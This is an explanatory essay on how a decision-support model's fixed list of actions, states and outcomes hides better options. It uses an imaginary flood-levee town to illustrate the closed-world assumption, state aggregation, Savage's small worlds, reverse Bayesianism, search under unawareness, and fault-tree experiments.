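# How the fixed ontology of a decision-support model forecloses options nobody considered

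## What a decision-support model fixes in advance

A decision-support model is a formal description of a choice, usually in software. Someone enters facts about a situation, and the model ranks the actions that a person or organization might take. A decision support system combines such a model with a database and a user interface. LIMSWiki's *Decision support system* traces the idea to research on organizational decisions at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in the late 1950s and early 1960s. Later systems include one that Texas Instruments finished in 1987, which helped United Airlines manage its airport gates, one that the Ridracoli dam in Italy has had since 1992 to interpret its monitoring data, and others that foresters use to schedule harvests.

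Before anyone can use a decision-support model, its designers must decide which features of the situation, which actions and which kinds of result it can represent, and how all of these relate. Together, these make up the model's *ontology*. The model cannot rank an action outside its ontology, however good that action would be.

### Building a flood model

An imaginary town sits on a river that floods. The council wants to know how high to build its levee and hires engineers to make a model.

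The engineers begin with *state variables*, the features of the situation that the model records and can use to distinguish cases. They pick the river's level, the height of the ground, and the number and value of the buildings. To save work, they treat two riverside districts as a single zone. Next they list the actions, which are to keep the present levee or raise it to one of several heights. The complete list is the *action space*. (Military staffs similarly present a commander with candidate plans, each called a *course of action*.) Then the engineers choose the *outcome categories*, the kinds of result that count for or against an action. They use two, construction cost and property damage.

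They then use simulations and records of past floods to estimate how each levee height would affect cost and damage. An estimate based on these records needs *data support*, meaning enough past cases in which someone took the action. Finally the model combines the estimates and ranks the heights.

Ossorio and Schneider (1982), in *Decisions and Decision Aids*, broke a sound decision into much the same parts: knowledge of the situation, knowledge of the options, principles for choosing, expected consequences, and the ability to combine them. They thought the options deserved more attention than they got, because which actions are open is "often far from trivial and far from obvious". A rat in a maze only has to turn left or right, but a decision maker is more like an architect, who has to think ahead to everything a first step will require later.

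They also explained why developers of decision aids neglect this. When people can't do what a situation calls for, they do something they can do instead. Developers had no theory of how people choose in real situations, so they mostly used the formalisms they already had, such as logic and probability. By the same reasoning, a firm that specializes in levees will probably deliver a comparison of levees.

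The timing makes this harder to notice. LIMSWiki lists the traditional phases of decision support as intelligence (noticing that a decision is necessary), design (developing the alternatives), choice and implementation. A council member who opens the finished software starts at the choice phase, after a design phase that may have ended years earlier and elsewhere.

### Three ways an option disappears

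An *omitted option* is an action or plan that is available in the world but that the model cannot express, whether or not anyone has thought of it.

The simplest case is an action missing from the list. Suppose the town could buy the most exposed homes and help their owners move uphill. The action space contains only levee heights, so the model does not rank relocation at all. Any resulting loss is just as hard to see. *Regret* is the value of the best available option minus the value of the one chosen, and the model can calculate it only against the options on its list. It can show the loss if the council builds the second-best levee, but its output would be the same whether relocation was better than every levee or a terrible idea.

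A plan can be surprising even when the model already includes every step in it. Ossorio and Schneider proposed two kinds of aid for finding options. One starts from the actions a person can take and works out where they could lead, and the other starts from a goal and looks for a sequence of actions that reaches it. Either could find a plan that nobody had in mind, because a long sequence of familiar steps can be very unfamiliar. But both begin with a fixed list of capabilities, and recombining them cannot produce a step that isn't on the list.

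A model can also exclude an option because it does not distinguish the situation that calls for it. The engineers' single riverside zone is an example of *state aggregation*, which means treating different situations as one state, so that they all receive the same recommendation. Suppose one of the two districts is low ground with old bungalows, and the other is higher ground with warehouses that can withstand some flooding. Even if the engineers add relocation to the list, the model can recommend it only for both districts or for neither. It cannot recommend the sensible plan, which is to move the bungalow owners and leave the warehouses alone.

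Terry Winograd, a computer scientist at Stanford, gives a medical example in an essay reprinted in Informatica's *Mind <> Computer* (1995). A doctor asks a nurse whether the patient is eating. Before an examination, this means "at this moment". With an anorexic patient it means something like "enough, over the past day", and after surgery it may mean "anything at all by mouth". The nurse knows which meaning the doctor intends, but a rule-based program with one symbol for eating can't distinguish them. Its designers can use a separate symbol for each meaning, and Winograd granted that this works for the cases they anticipate.

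Every usable model aggregates states, so aggregation is not a mistake in itself, but merging cases does harm when they need different actions. *Plans and Situated Actions*, Lucy Suchman's study of people using a supposedly intelligent machine, describes the machine's insensitivity to particular circumstances as both a central resource for the design and a fundamental limitation.

The remaining way is subtler, because the model may list an option but be unable to represent the reason for choosing it. The townspeople use the riverbank for fishing, launching boats and walking, and a high levee would block their way, but the model has no outcome category for access to the river. Suppose someone adds a levee with steps and a boat landing. It costs more than a plain levee of the same height and prevents no more damage, so the model must rank it lower, whatever the flood conditions. Designers who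 want a tidy list will soon delete the option because it never ranks first.

Winograd worried about this in programs that review physicians' work. Such a program gives weight to some aspects of care and leaves others out. He expected that if doctors' pay or promotion depended on the review, their practice would gradually shift towards the aspects it counts.

These gaps compound. If the town adds relocation to the model's options but changes nothing else, the model will still leave out the benefit of the riverbank that relocation keeps open, and will still apply relocation to the warehouses.

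### The closed-world assumption

All of this depends on a rule that designers seldom write down. It is easiest to see in an automated planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. Here is a definition of one action, closing a floodgate *g*:

```
Action:         close-gate(g)
Preconditions:  open(g), crew-at(g)
Effects:        closed(g), not open(g)
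```

The preconditions must hold before the planner can use the action, and the effects are the changes it makes. Suppose the starting description says that gate 3 is open but doesn't mention a crew. The planner then treats "there is a crew at gate 3" as false. If no other action can bring a crew there, it reports that no plan exists. It does so even if a farmer who lives beside the gate has a key and could shut it in five minutes, because leaving him out of the model is enough to exclude him.

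This is the *closed-world assumption*, the rule that whatever the model does not state is false or impossible. Logicians normally apply the term to facts, like the missing crew, but here it also covers actions and their effects. An undefined action is impossible, and an effect left out of an action's definition does not happen, so in this planner closing a gate never makes rainwater back up into the streets behind it.

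Designers need the rule because without it they would have to write out everything that is not the case, and they would never finish. When a railway timetable shows no train at 3.15, people likewise conclude that there isn't one. That inference is sound because a timetable is more or less complete. The same inference is unsound for a list of things a town could do about floods, because such a list is incomplete.

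A *catch-all*, a residual entry such as "none of these", leaves some room for options outside the model's list. But it doesn't identify those options, so nobody can estimate their cost.

### Faults that look similar

Some better-known faults can lead to the same bad levee, but they need different repairs. If the river gauge reads too low, the town has wrong data. Replacing the gauge corrects the data but leaves the list of actions unchanged.

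If the council cares mostly about damage to homes and the engineers have put most of the weight on building cost, the model has the wrong objective. This is similar to not counting the riverbank, because giving a category zero weight has the same effect on the ranking as leaving it out. But a council member can find a zero weight in the settings and object to it.

Automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's advice too readily, is a fault in how people use a model's output. A council with this habit builds the levee the model ranks first. Automation bias probably makes omissions worse, since people who never question the ranking are unlikely to question the list of options. But even a council that checks every figure could argue only about levee heights and never consider an option the model omits.

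### Rejected options and options nobody thought of

An option can end up missing from the list in more than one way. Perhaps the engineers discussed relocation and dropped it because the council had no legal power to buy homes, or because no similar town had tried it and they had no supporting data. In that case they decided to leave it out, someone may have recorded why, and the town can reconsider if the law changes.

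Or perhaps the engineers never thought of relocation. This is *unawareness*, which differs from being unsure how likely a possibility is. Engineers who doubt that relocation would work can give it a low score, but they can't score it if they haven't thought of it.

Denning (1988) drew a similar distinction in *Blindness in Designing Intelligent Systems*. A "known unknown" is something a person doesn't know but knows how to find out. With an "unknown unknown", the person doesn't know there is anything to find out and lacks the words to discuss it. Denning's example is a medical diagnosis program written before anyone understood the immune system. It could not name an immune disease, and its designers could not have written a procedure for the diseases they were missing. Denning argued that medical researchers, unlike the program, could eventually recognize the gap.

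The two histories look the same to the user, because in both cases the option is missing from the list. "Nobody thought of it" often means that nobody who built the model did. The families in the bungalows may have talked about moving for years. Minutes may record an option that the designers rejected, and letters of complaint may record one that only outsiders proposed, but an option that nobody has imagined leaves no trace until somebody imagines it. Documented cases will therefore mostly be of the two milder kinds.

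### Where the criticism came from

Denning took the word "blindness" from Winograd and Flores's *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986). Winograd had spent years in artificial intelligence research, and Flores had been Minister of Economics and Minister of Finance in Chile under Salvador Allende. They drew on the philosopher Martin Heidegger and held that people interpret everything against a background of beliefs and assumptions that "cannot all be made explicit".

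Denning explains that skilled people mostly act without describing to themselves what they are doing, until a "breakdown" interrupts them. The designer of an expert system (a program of if-then rules that stands in for a specialist) has to work from descriptions of the specialist's actions. These descriptions always leave something out, so designing the system hides part of the specialist's work from the designer. For example, an engineer asked for a robot that hits home runs will try to calculate the path of the ball. Professional hitters say things like "the ball was just hanging in the air". This is useless as a description, but it gave Denning the idea of a robot that learns from its own swings instead.

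Even when a model learns, its designer fixes some choices in advance. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus pointed out in the same issue of Informatica that choosing a neural network's architecture already rules out certain generalizations.

Winograd used CADUCEUS, a diagnostic program with 500 disease profiles and 6,500 rules, as a counterexample to the idea that writing more rules would solve the problem. After fifteen years of work it was right, by one report, in only 75% of carefully selected test cases, and the physician behind it believed that another 50 diseases would make it workable. This is some evidence against relying on more rules, but one program's score can't show that no list is ever long enough, and the figure doesn't distinguish errors caused by missing entries from other errors.

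John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, complained in *Winograd's vagueness* (1986) that the book attacked the "rationalistic orientation" without presenting arguments he could answer. He admitted that some of its examples caused trouble for existing formalisms, but expected the remedy to come from non-monotonic reasoning, a kind of logic in which a new fact can cancel an old conclusion, much as news of a crew at gate 3 cancels the assumption that there is none. The disagreement is over whether all representation hides things or only poor representation does. It matters less for the town, because a better logic could make relocation easier to add, but someone would still have to think of adding it.

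Philip Agre's *Surveillance and capture* (1994) described how organizations rearrange human activities so that computers can track them. His *Changing Places* (2001) set out the method in five stages, with a library as the example. An analyst reduces the activity to basic elements (patrons, books, checking out, returning, declaring missing), then writes a grammar that generates every permitted sequence of these actions. The library imposes the grammar on people, for instance with a theft alarm and a guard at the door, and installs instruments such as bar codes to record each step. Finally, it puts the records to new uses.

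When a library requires people to follow the model's grammar, actions missing from the software are also left out of the library's procedures. If a reader passes a book straight to the next person in the queue, the system cannot parse what happened. Since the records contain only permitted actions, they never accumulate data on any other kind.

Agre thought that the more structure a system imposes, the more it can do for people, but that it also brings extra form-filling, slower work and sometimes conflict over surveillance. Winograd likewise meant it partly as praise when he compared expert systems to bureaucracies, since both are precise and predictable. Both work best where conditions are stable and repetitive, which is truer of a lending library than of a flood plain.

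## What can be proved about options outside the model

A little arithmetic is enough to show how a short list of actions can hide a large loss. Call the actions on the model's list A, and call everything the town could really do B. The model returns the action in A with the highest value, which is trivially a member of A, so the regret it can calculate may differ from the true regret:

```
Regret inside the model = best value in A - value of the action chosen
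True regret             = best value in B - value of the action chosen
```

If the software has no bugs, the regret calculated inside the model is always zero, but the true regret is positive whenever an option outside the list is better.

### The price of a missing action

Suppose the engineers' estimates for the flooding town are accurate and come to these invented amounts, in millions. Expected damage is the average damage across all possible floods, with each flood weighted by its probability.

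| Action | Building cost | Expected damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 m levee | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| 2 m levee | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Relocation (omitted) | 6 | 2 | 8 |

The model compares options with total costs of 20, 14 and 12 million, and recommends the 2 m levee, which has the lowest total. Regret inside the model is therefore zero. But relocation, which the model leaves out, would cost 8 million, so the true regret is 4 million, a third of what the town will pay and lose with the levee.

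Careful engineers will then run a sensitivity analysis, changing the uncertain inputs to see whether the recommendation changes. If all the damage estimates are 25% too low, the listed totals become 25, 16.25 and 12.75. If they are all 25% too high, the totals become 15, 11.75 and 11.25. The 2 m levee wins both times, and damage would have to fall by more than a third before the 1 m levee became cheaper, so the engineers can truthfully tell the council that their recommendation is robust. But relocation would cost 8.5 in the bad case and 7.5 in the good one, so the true regret hardly changes. Relocation is cheaper than the 2 m levee in both cases, and changing all the damage figures by the same percentage could not reverse that.

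The same goes for a proposal to pay for a better flood study. If the study can only change the damage estimate within that 25% range, no result would change the ranking, so the study has no value under the model.

The test is less reassuring if the errors are independent. Damage might be 25% lower than estimated behind the 1 m levee and 25% higher behind the 2 m levee, in which case the 1 m levee comes out ahead, at 11.75 against 12.75. This is a useful warning that the two levees are close, but it will probably lead the council to study levees more carefully rather than look for other options.

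The model does put one limit on the loss. Neither cost nor damage can be negative, so no omitted option can have a total below zero, and the true regret can't exceed 12 million. This bound is crude, but it's useful for deciding how hard to search for more options. If the best listed action had a total of only 50,000, it wouldn't be worth spending a year looking for a better one.

A longer list of actions can lead to a worse choice. Adding an action can never lower the best true value on the list, but the model recommends the action with the best *estimated* value. Suppose the engineers add an inflatable barrier whose true total is 15 million but optimistically estimate it at 10 million. The model now recommends the barrier, and the town ends up 3 million worse off than if nobody had thought of barriers. As more poorly understood options are added to a list, the model becomes more likely to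 recommend one because its value was overestimated.

### The price of a missing distinction

State aggregation can cause a loss of the same size even when every useful action is on the list. Suppose a region has many riverside districts of two equally common types. In one type, rain collects in the streets, so drainage is worth 10 and walls are worth nothing. In the other, the river overflows, so walls are worth 10 and drainage is worth nothing. A warning system is worth 6 in both because it gives people time to move themselves and their belongings.

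| Action | Rain-flooded district | River-flooded district | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drainage | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Walls | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Warnings | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A model without a state variable for the type of flooding can compare measures only by their averages, so it recommends warnings everywhere, which yields 6. Matching the measure to each district's type of flooding would yield 10.

Warnings are not the best action in either type of district, but they become the best choice once the types are merged. Tossing a coin in each district to choose between drainage and walls gives an expected benefit of only 5. Records from another ten thousand districts would only make the engineers more confident in their estimates of 5, 5 and 6. An evaluation comparing districts with warnings to districts with nothing would show a benefit of 6, so the warnings would look like a success.

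In general, choosing the best option for each type gives an average value at least as high as choosing the best single option for all types. The difference is the value of distinguishing the types. Here it is 4 per district, so a survey to identify each district's type would be worth doing if it cost less than that per district.

The harm from merging depends on the options' values, and the number of situations merged is a poor guide to it. If warnings were worth 11 in both types, the merged model would lose nothing. If four districts in five flooded from rain, drainage would average 8, walls 2 and warnings 6, and the model would recommend drainage. The average loss would be only 2, but all of it would fall on the one district in five that floods from the river, where drains are useless.

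### Savage's small worlds

In 1954 the American statistician Leonard Savage published the axioms that much later work on rational choice starts from. In his theory, a *state* is a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant, a *consequence* is anything that may happen to the person, and an *act* assigns a consequence to every state. Someone whose preferences among acts obey the axioms behaves as if they assigned a probability to each state and a numerical utility to each consequence, and chose the act with the highest expected utility.

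Savage's best-known example is an omelette. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and the sixth may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to check, or throw it away. Savage considered the complaint that a spoiled omelette leads to further decisions, such as what to eat instead. He replied that in that case the list of acts was inadequate, and that "break into bowl" should be split into several acts, one of which is to break the egg into the bowl and have toast if the omelette is spoiled.

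If people took this reasoning all the way, they would have to choose a single plan for their whole lives, covering every contingency. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous", because nobody can even plan a picnic or play a game of chess that way. People instead confine their attention to a *small world*, a simplified problem in which they can look at all the acts and all the states. He described a small world as derived from a larger one by neglecting some distinctions between states, which is state aggregation.

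Savage thought that small worlds were unavoidable, but openly admitted that he couldn't formulate criteria for selecting them. He suspected that the choice was a matter of judgment and experience, and took some comfort from the fact that people have plenty of practice at it and mostly agree. Such agreement is reasonable grounds for comfort when the decision is about making an omelette, but weaker grounds when it relies on a flood model, because the people who agree may all be levee engineers who overlook the same options.

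He also noticed that the consequences treated as certain in a small world are really further gambles in the larger world. For example, a small world might treat the choice between a sedan and a convertible at the same price as a choice between two definite results, but the convertible is worth much more to a buyer who ends up taking a long holiday somewhere warm.

This can distort the probabilities too. Suppose the council thinks a wet decade and a dry one are equally likely, and can choose between two tickets. One wins a riverside plot if the decade is dry, and the other wins the same plot if it is wet. The plot is worth 3 in a dry decade and 1 in a wet one, so the council prefers the dry ticket. An analyst who treats the plot as a prize of fixed value, and works out the council's beliefs from many bets of this kind, will wrongly conclude that the council puts the chance of a dry decade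 at 75% rather than 50%, even though the council's choices are consistent and the analyst has followed the theory.

Savage called a small world like this a "pseudo-microcosm". It satisfies all the axioms but gives different probabilities from the larger world. He found a condition that rules it out, roughly that the difference in value between prizes must not depend on the event people are betting on. But he complained that the condition "seems incapable of verification without taking the grand world much too seriously". He thought the risk of being misled was remote, but still considered the lack of a usable test "ground for caution". A decision-support model's internal consistency therefore cannot show that its ontology is adequate.

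### What to believe after noticing something new

People sometimes have to add possibilities to a small world, the limited set that a model covers. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for changing one's mind, can only remove them. People who follow it strike out the possibilities that the evidence has excluded and scale up the probabilities of the rest. Engineers can't use it to add a possibility they were unaware of, because they never gave that possibility a probability.

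Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed that when a new possibility is discovered, the old ones should keep their relative probabilities. Suppose the engineers expect the next flood to come from heavy rain (60%) or melting snow (40%), and then someone mentions the old dam upstream. If they give the dam a probability of 10%, the probability of rain drops to 54% and that of snow to 36%, which is still a ratio of three to two. The rule is called reverse Bayesianism because if they later rule out the dam, Bayes' rule returns the probabilities to 60% and 40%.

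Karni and Vierø prove the rule by assuming that people maximize expected utility both before and after the discovery, and that their ranking of lotteries over familiar results stays the same. They also assume that the discovery doesn't change a person's preference between two acts that differ only in the old states. Given the other assumptions, this last assumption is equivalent to keeping the ratios fixed, so someone who doubts the rule will probably doubt the assumption too.

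Their treatment of new actions matters most for omitted options. In their framework, a state specifies the result of each action. With two actions (keep the levee or raise it) and two results (dry or flooded), there are four states. If the engineers notice a third possible result, such as a burst levee, there are nine states. If they instead notice a third action, relocation, there are eight, because each of the four original states splits in two according to whether the relocated homes would stay dry.

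The rule requires the probabilities of the two halves of each split state to add up to the probability of the original, but it doesn't specify how to divide that probability. The engineers could put all of it on the halves where relocation works, or all of it on the halves where relocation fails, and still follow the rule. So when the council notices relocation, the rule preserves everything the council believed about levees but gives it no estimate for relocation. Karni and Vierø acknowledge that their theory "does not predict the probability of the new events". They point out, fairly, that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't tell people what probabilities to start with either, but the council still needs an estimate for relocation.

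### Objections to reverse Bayesianism

Even the part about old beliefs is in dispute. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021), the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson argued that the rule is not a general requirement of rationality, though they accepted it for the restricted settings in which its defenders work. In one example, someone sees their partner entering their best friend's house on an evening when the partner had claimed to be working late, and concludes that the two are having an affair. Then another friend suggests that they might be planning a surprise birthday party. The person can now rationally consider an affair less likely relative to a warm friendship, which changes the ratio.

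It can also happen when a person draws a finer distinction. A filmgoer knows that tonight's film is either a thriller or a comedy, in French or German. It then occurs to them that the language might be easy or hard to follow. They think the cinema's owner is simple-minded and will have picked something easy, and they associate easy language with thrillers. They now consider a thriller more likely relative to a comedy, although they haven't thought of any new genre.

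In all these cases, the new possibility is evidence about the old ones. The same could happen with the dam if thinking about it reminded the engineers that it holds back most of the snowmelt. Three to two would then no longer be the right ratio of rain to snow.

A defender of the rule can reply that noticing the new possibility leaves the ratios unchanged, and that they change only in a second step, when one learns from it. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial, because nothing happens between the two steps that would explain the second. They think the rule is right when the new possibility is irrelevant to the comparison between the old ones. They also tried a weaker rule, which keeps the old probabilities fixed on the supposition that the truth lies among the old possibilities, and found that it fails in the cinema case for the same reason.

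*Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes* (Mahtani 2021) uses only a little arithmetic to raise an objection that seems to me harder to answer.

A guest in a flat shared by a landlord and a tenant called Bob hears singing from the shower. The guest thinks there is a 50% chance that it is the landlord and a 50% chance that it is Bob. Since Bob is the only tenant the guest knows of, "a tenant is singing" also gets 50%. The guest then realises there might be another tenant. Because "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" started out equally probable, the rule keeps them equal. That leaves zero probability that the other tenant is singing, so the guest must treat the newly noticed possibility as impossible.

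Comparing only possibilities that exclude each other doesn't help. The landlord was as likely as Bob and also as likely as "a tenant", so both ratios stay fixed and the other tenant still gets zero. A natural repair is to keep the landlord as likely as Bob and let "a tenant" become more likely, but this fails in Mahtani's second case. Someone about to see a fair coin tossed believes that the tails side always shows a lion, then realizes that some coins show Stonehenge there. If heads stays as likely as the lion and Stonehenge gets 20%, heads drops to 40% and tails rises to 60%, which is absurd for a fair coin. Heads and tails should stay equally likely instead. The two cases have the same structure, so a rule based only on structure can't get both right.

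Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds by dividing the process into two stages. People first work out how their set of possibilities has changed, then extend their beliefs to the new set. On this view, Mahtani's cases show that the first stage needs its own theory before anyone can state a rule for the second. Until there is such a rule, it is more cautious for engineers revising a flood model to re-estimate the old probabilities after adding something new than to rescale them.

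### Putting a value on the unforeseen

Steele and Stefánsson doubt that it makes sense in general to avoid the problem by reserving some probability for a catch-all from the start. To define "everything else", a person would need a complete set of possibilities from which to subtract the ones they can describe, and it's hard to see how they could have access to it. Steele and Stefánsson concede that people do hold vague beliefs of the form "we have probably missed something", but deny that a rational person must always have one.

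Economists have tried to put such beliefs to work anyway. Karni and Vierø (2016) extended their theory to people who expect to discover unknown consequences, with a probability for the discovery and a utility for consequences that nobody can describe and that may not exist. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) takes a similar approach to decision makers who are learning how causes and effects are connected. They know that they may be missing something, so they put a personal value, v, on learning something unforeseeable. If an action has a chance x of revealing such a thing, then

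```
value of the action = x * v + (1 - x) * ordinary expected value
```

Suppose a public consultation has a 20% chance of turning up something unforeseeable, which the council values at v, and is otherwise worth 7. The alternative is a sure 8. If v is 20, the consultation is worth 9.6 and the council should hold it, but if v is 10, it is worth 7.6 and the council should not. The formula gives a curious council a coherent reason to consult people, but the answer depends on v, and a council that disagrees about v has no obvious way to settle it.

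### How long to search for a missing action

Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010), in *MDPs with Unawareness*, asked when a search for missing actions can be expected to succeed. They started from the Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model of repeated decisions. At each step the decision maker is in some state and picks an action, which brings a reward and leads, with certain probabilities, to a next state. In their version, the decision maker doesn't know all the actions but realizes there may be more.

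This person has one extra move, called *explore*, which leaves the state unchanged and may reveal a new action. In chess, exploring corresponds to thinking. D(j,t) is the chance that attempt t succeeds when j actions remain undiscovered and all earlier attempts have failed. Halpern and colleagues assume that D never falls as j rises, since finding a new action should be no harder when there are more to find.

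D rises with t if each failure leaves less to check, as when someone feels for the power button on a new phone. It falls if each failure makes the searcher more discouraged, as when someone looks for a mathematical proof. It stays constant if each attempt is a random draw from the same set of candidates.

The main result concerns D(1,t), the chance of success when only one action is missing. If the infinite sum D(1,1) + D(1,2) + D(1,3) + ... is finite, and no single attempt is certain to succeed, then no method can guarantee near-optimal play. "Near-optimal" means that, for any margin and any level of confidence short of certainty, the decision maker eventually earns, with that confidence, an average reward within that margin of the best achievable. The theorem also requires that at least one action is undiscovered, that the highest possible reward exceeds what the known actions can earn,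 and that the decision maker knows of at least two states. If the decision maker knows of only one state, the sum must use D(j,t), where j is the actual number of missing actions.

An algorithm called URMAX can learn near-optimal play if the sum of D(1,t) is infinite, but no algorithm can do so if the sum is finite.

Their simplest example shows why. There is one state and one known action, with a reward of 8, say. There is also exactly one undiscovered action, with a reward of 12. The decision maker knows all of this and lacks only the action itself. Let D = 1/(t+1)², so that the first attempt has a 1 in 4 chance, the second 1 in 9, and the third 1 in 16. The chance of still missing the better action after t attempts is the product of all the chances of failure:

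```
(1 - 1/4) * (1 - 1/9) * ... * (1 - 1/(t+1)^2) = (t+2) / (2(t+1))
```

Each factor in the product splits into two fractions, and nearly all of these cancel. The result approaches one half but always stays above it. The search is therefore more likely than not to fail, however long it goes on, and no strategy can have an expected reward above 10.

Compare this with a search in which D is always 0.1, where the chance of still missing the action is 0.9 multiplied by itself t times:

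| Attempts so far | Still missing, D = 1/(t+1)² | Still missing, D = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0% | 90.0% |
| 5 | 58.3% | 59.0% |
| 10 | 54.5% | 34.9% |
| 50 | 51.0% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 50.5% | 0.003% |

The search with the falling D is ahead for the first five attempts. A council that stops looking for alternatives after five meetings could not tell which kind of search it had been running.

Discovery can be slow even when the sum is infinite. If D = 1/(t+1), the chance of still missing the action after t attempts is 1/(t+1), so it takes 99 attempts to reduce that chance to 1%, compared with 44 when D stays at 0.1. If D shrinks slightly faster, roughly like 1/(t ln t), the sum is still infinite, but it takes about 22,000 attempts to reach 10% and 485 million to reach 5%. Halpern and colleagues prove that the time needed grows exponentially in cases like this. They conclude that, in robotics,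 human engineers have to design the actions themselves when discovery is this unlikely. In *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness*, Innes and Lascarides (2019) instead let an expert tell the learner about missing actions.

The good cases are those in which people understand the space they are searching. Halpern and colleagues mention learning to fly a helicopter, where a learner can reduce the possible control inputs to a finite set and try them at random, so D is constant. A town could similarly go through a catalogue of 200 flood measures that other towns have used. The council will find relocation in at most 200 steps if the catalogue includes it; otherwise, D is zero throughout.

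It also helps to know an upper limit on the number of actions, at least in odd cases where having more missing actions makes each one harder to discover. Halpern and colleagues construct a case in which a decision maker who knows such a limit can find all the actions in reasonable time. If the decision maker doesn't know a limit, there is always some version of the problem in which they have a 90% chance of getting at most a tenth of the best reward.

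### Why unknown states are easier

Unknown states cause much less trouble in this framework, because a decision maker can reach a new state through familiar actions. In *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied a learning program that discovers states in this way. It initially gives a new state the average value of the states it already has, then learns from experience. They proved that its total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

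Two of their assumptions limit what this means for omitted options. The list of actions is fixed, so they measure regret against the best policy that uses only those actions. They also assume that, with high probability, no unknown state is worth more than the average known one. This suits their example of a spacecraft leaving a comfortable home planet, but it rules out most cases in which overlooking something leads to a large loss.

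Their program can also detect when a state is new. When users of the model with merged districts enter a river-flooded district, it gets the same description as a rain-flooded one, so the model can't detect that anything is new.

### How often real models miss something valuable

None of this mathematics shows how often real models omit something valuable. The figure of 8 million for relocation is invented, and at 13 million the omission would have cost the town nothing. The impossibility theorem establishes that any given method fails on some problem, but not whether a town is likely to face that problem. It also takes D as given, and a planning office has no obvious way to measure its own D.

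To estimate how often models can't express good options, someone would have to sample models in use, look for such options, and work out what they would have been worth. The count would be a minimum, because it would include only options that somebody had thought of.

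## Experiments on people working from a given list or suggestion

Designers who admit that a model has gaps usually point out that a person makes the final decision. If the flood software can rank only levees, a council member who knows the families in the bungalows can still propose relocation. *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (Smith et al., 1997) describes relying on a person this way as the typical "safety valve" for brittle software, which does badly in situations its designers didn't plan for. The paper says brittleness can arise when designers fail to anticipate a situation or knowingly use an oversimplified model to save time or money.

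The safety valve works only if someone suspects that the list is incomplete, thinks of relocation, and prefers it to a levee that the computer recommends. Psychologists have tested each of these steps, mostly in separate experiments.

### The car that wouldn't start

The best-known experiment is about causes rather than actions. In *Fault Trees* (2012, first published in 1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein studied a diagram that engineers use to estimate risks. A fault tree starts with a failure and branches into its possible causes. The one they used was for a car that fails to start.

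The full tree divided the reasons a car might not start into six named branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Some students saw this tree, and others saw a version with three of the named branches removed. They all had to imagine 100 trips delayed by a car that wouldn't start, and divide the delays among the branches they saw. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reprints the instructions, which told the students that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities".

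The 93 students who saw the full tree put 7.8% of the delays under "all other problems" and 39% under starting, ignition and mischief combined. If the students whose tree lacked those three branches had fully allowed for what was missing, they would have put 46.8% under "all other problems", but they put 14% there.

| Who | Branches removed | Catch-all in full tree | Catch-all expected after removal | Catch-all actually given |
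|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The first student group moved only about a sixth of the missing branches' probability to the catch-all. The second moved a little over a quarter, although its tree lacked the battery, which students with the full tree considered the most common cause. Both groups gave the rest to the remaining branches. The battery's share rose from 26% to 43% when starting, ignition and mischief were removed from the tree.

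A second study found the same thing, and people in it who saw a shortened tree also thought starting failures of every kind were less likely. Similarly, a council that reads a short list of ways the town could flood may underestimate the missing causes and also think floods are rarer than it would after reading a full list.

The experiment shows that people's estimates depend heavily on which causes someone else chose to draw, even after a warning that the drawing is incomplete. It doesn't measure how wrong anyone was about cars, because the expected shares in the table come from other students' guesses, not from garage records.

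Fischhoff and colleagues repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about fifteen years of experience. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as ordinary people. This seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing probability to the catch-all, against 16% for students with the same branches missing. Only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 the shortened one, so the existence and size of this gap are not very certain, but the results suggest that knowing about cars helped. The mechanics still put more than half of the missing probability in the wrong place.

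The way a designer divides a list also affects how much weight people give its contents. When Fischhoff and colleagues split one branch into two, people gave its contents more weight in total. Adding more detail to the branches had only small effects. By analogy, a flood model that lists four levee heights separately but has only one entry for "other measures" may make levees look like most of what a town can do, even before anyone has read the cost estimates.

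Professionals who build such lists also leave things out, and Slovic and colleagues collected examples. In one, flood planners overlooked that dams and levees make people feel safe enough to build more on the flood plain. Floods become rarer but each does more damage, and the average yearly loss ends up higher than before the dams. In another, the designers of the DC-10 airliner hadn't realized that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital controls. These cases were picked because they went wrong, so they don't show how common such omissions are.

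### Why the catch-all gets too little

The students may have been trusting the tree's author, which is often sensible. Somebody who draws a diagram of car trouble has presumably included the main kinds of trouble, so it would be reasonable to infer that the rest is minor.

In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested this explanation against two others. They varied how credible the story behind the tree was, asked people to think of causes of the fault, and separately had people sort causes into categories. People had clear ideas about what a credible fault tree looks like, but credibility explained none of the shortfall in the catch-all.

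Availability explained much more. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily examples come to mind, and a label like "all other problems" brings few to mind. Ambiguity added to the problem when a cause could fit more than one category. With the ignition branch gone, for example, someone might file a dirty spark plug under engine problems instead of "all other problems", where it belonged.

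Misplaced trust is not the problem, so designers can't fix it by stating plainly that their list is incomplete. The car experiment already included such a statement, but people who don't think of a dead battery can't give that possibility much weight, even when told that the list leaves things out.

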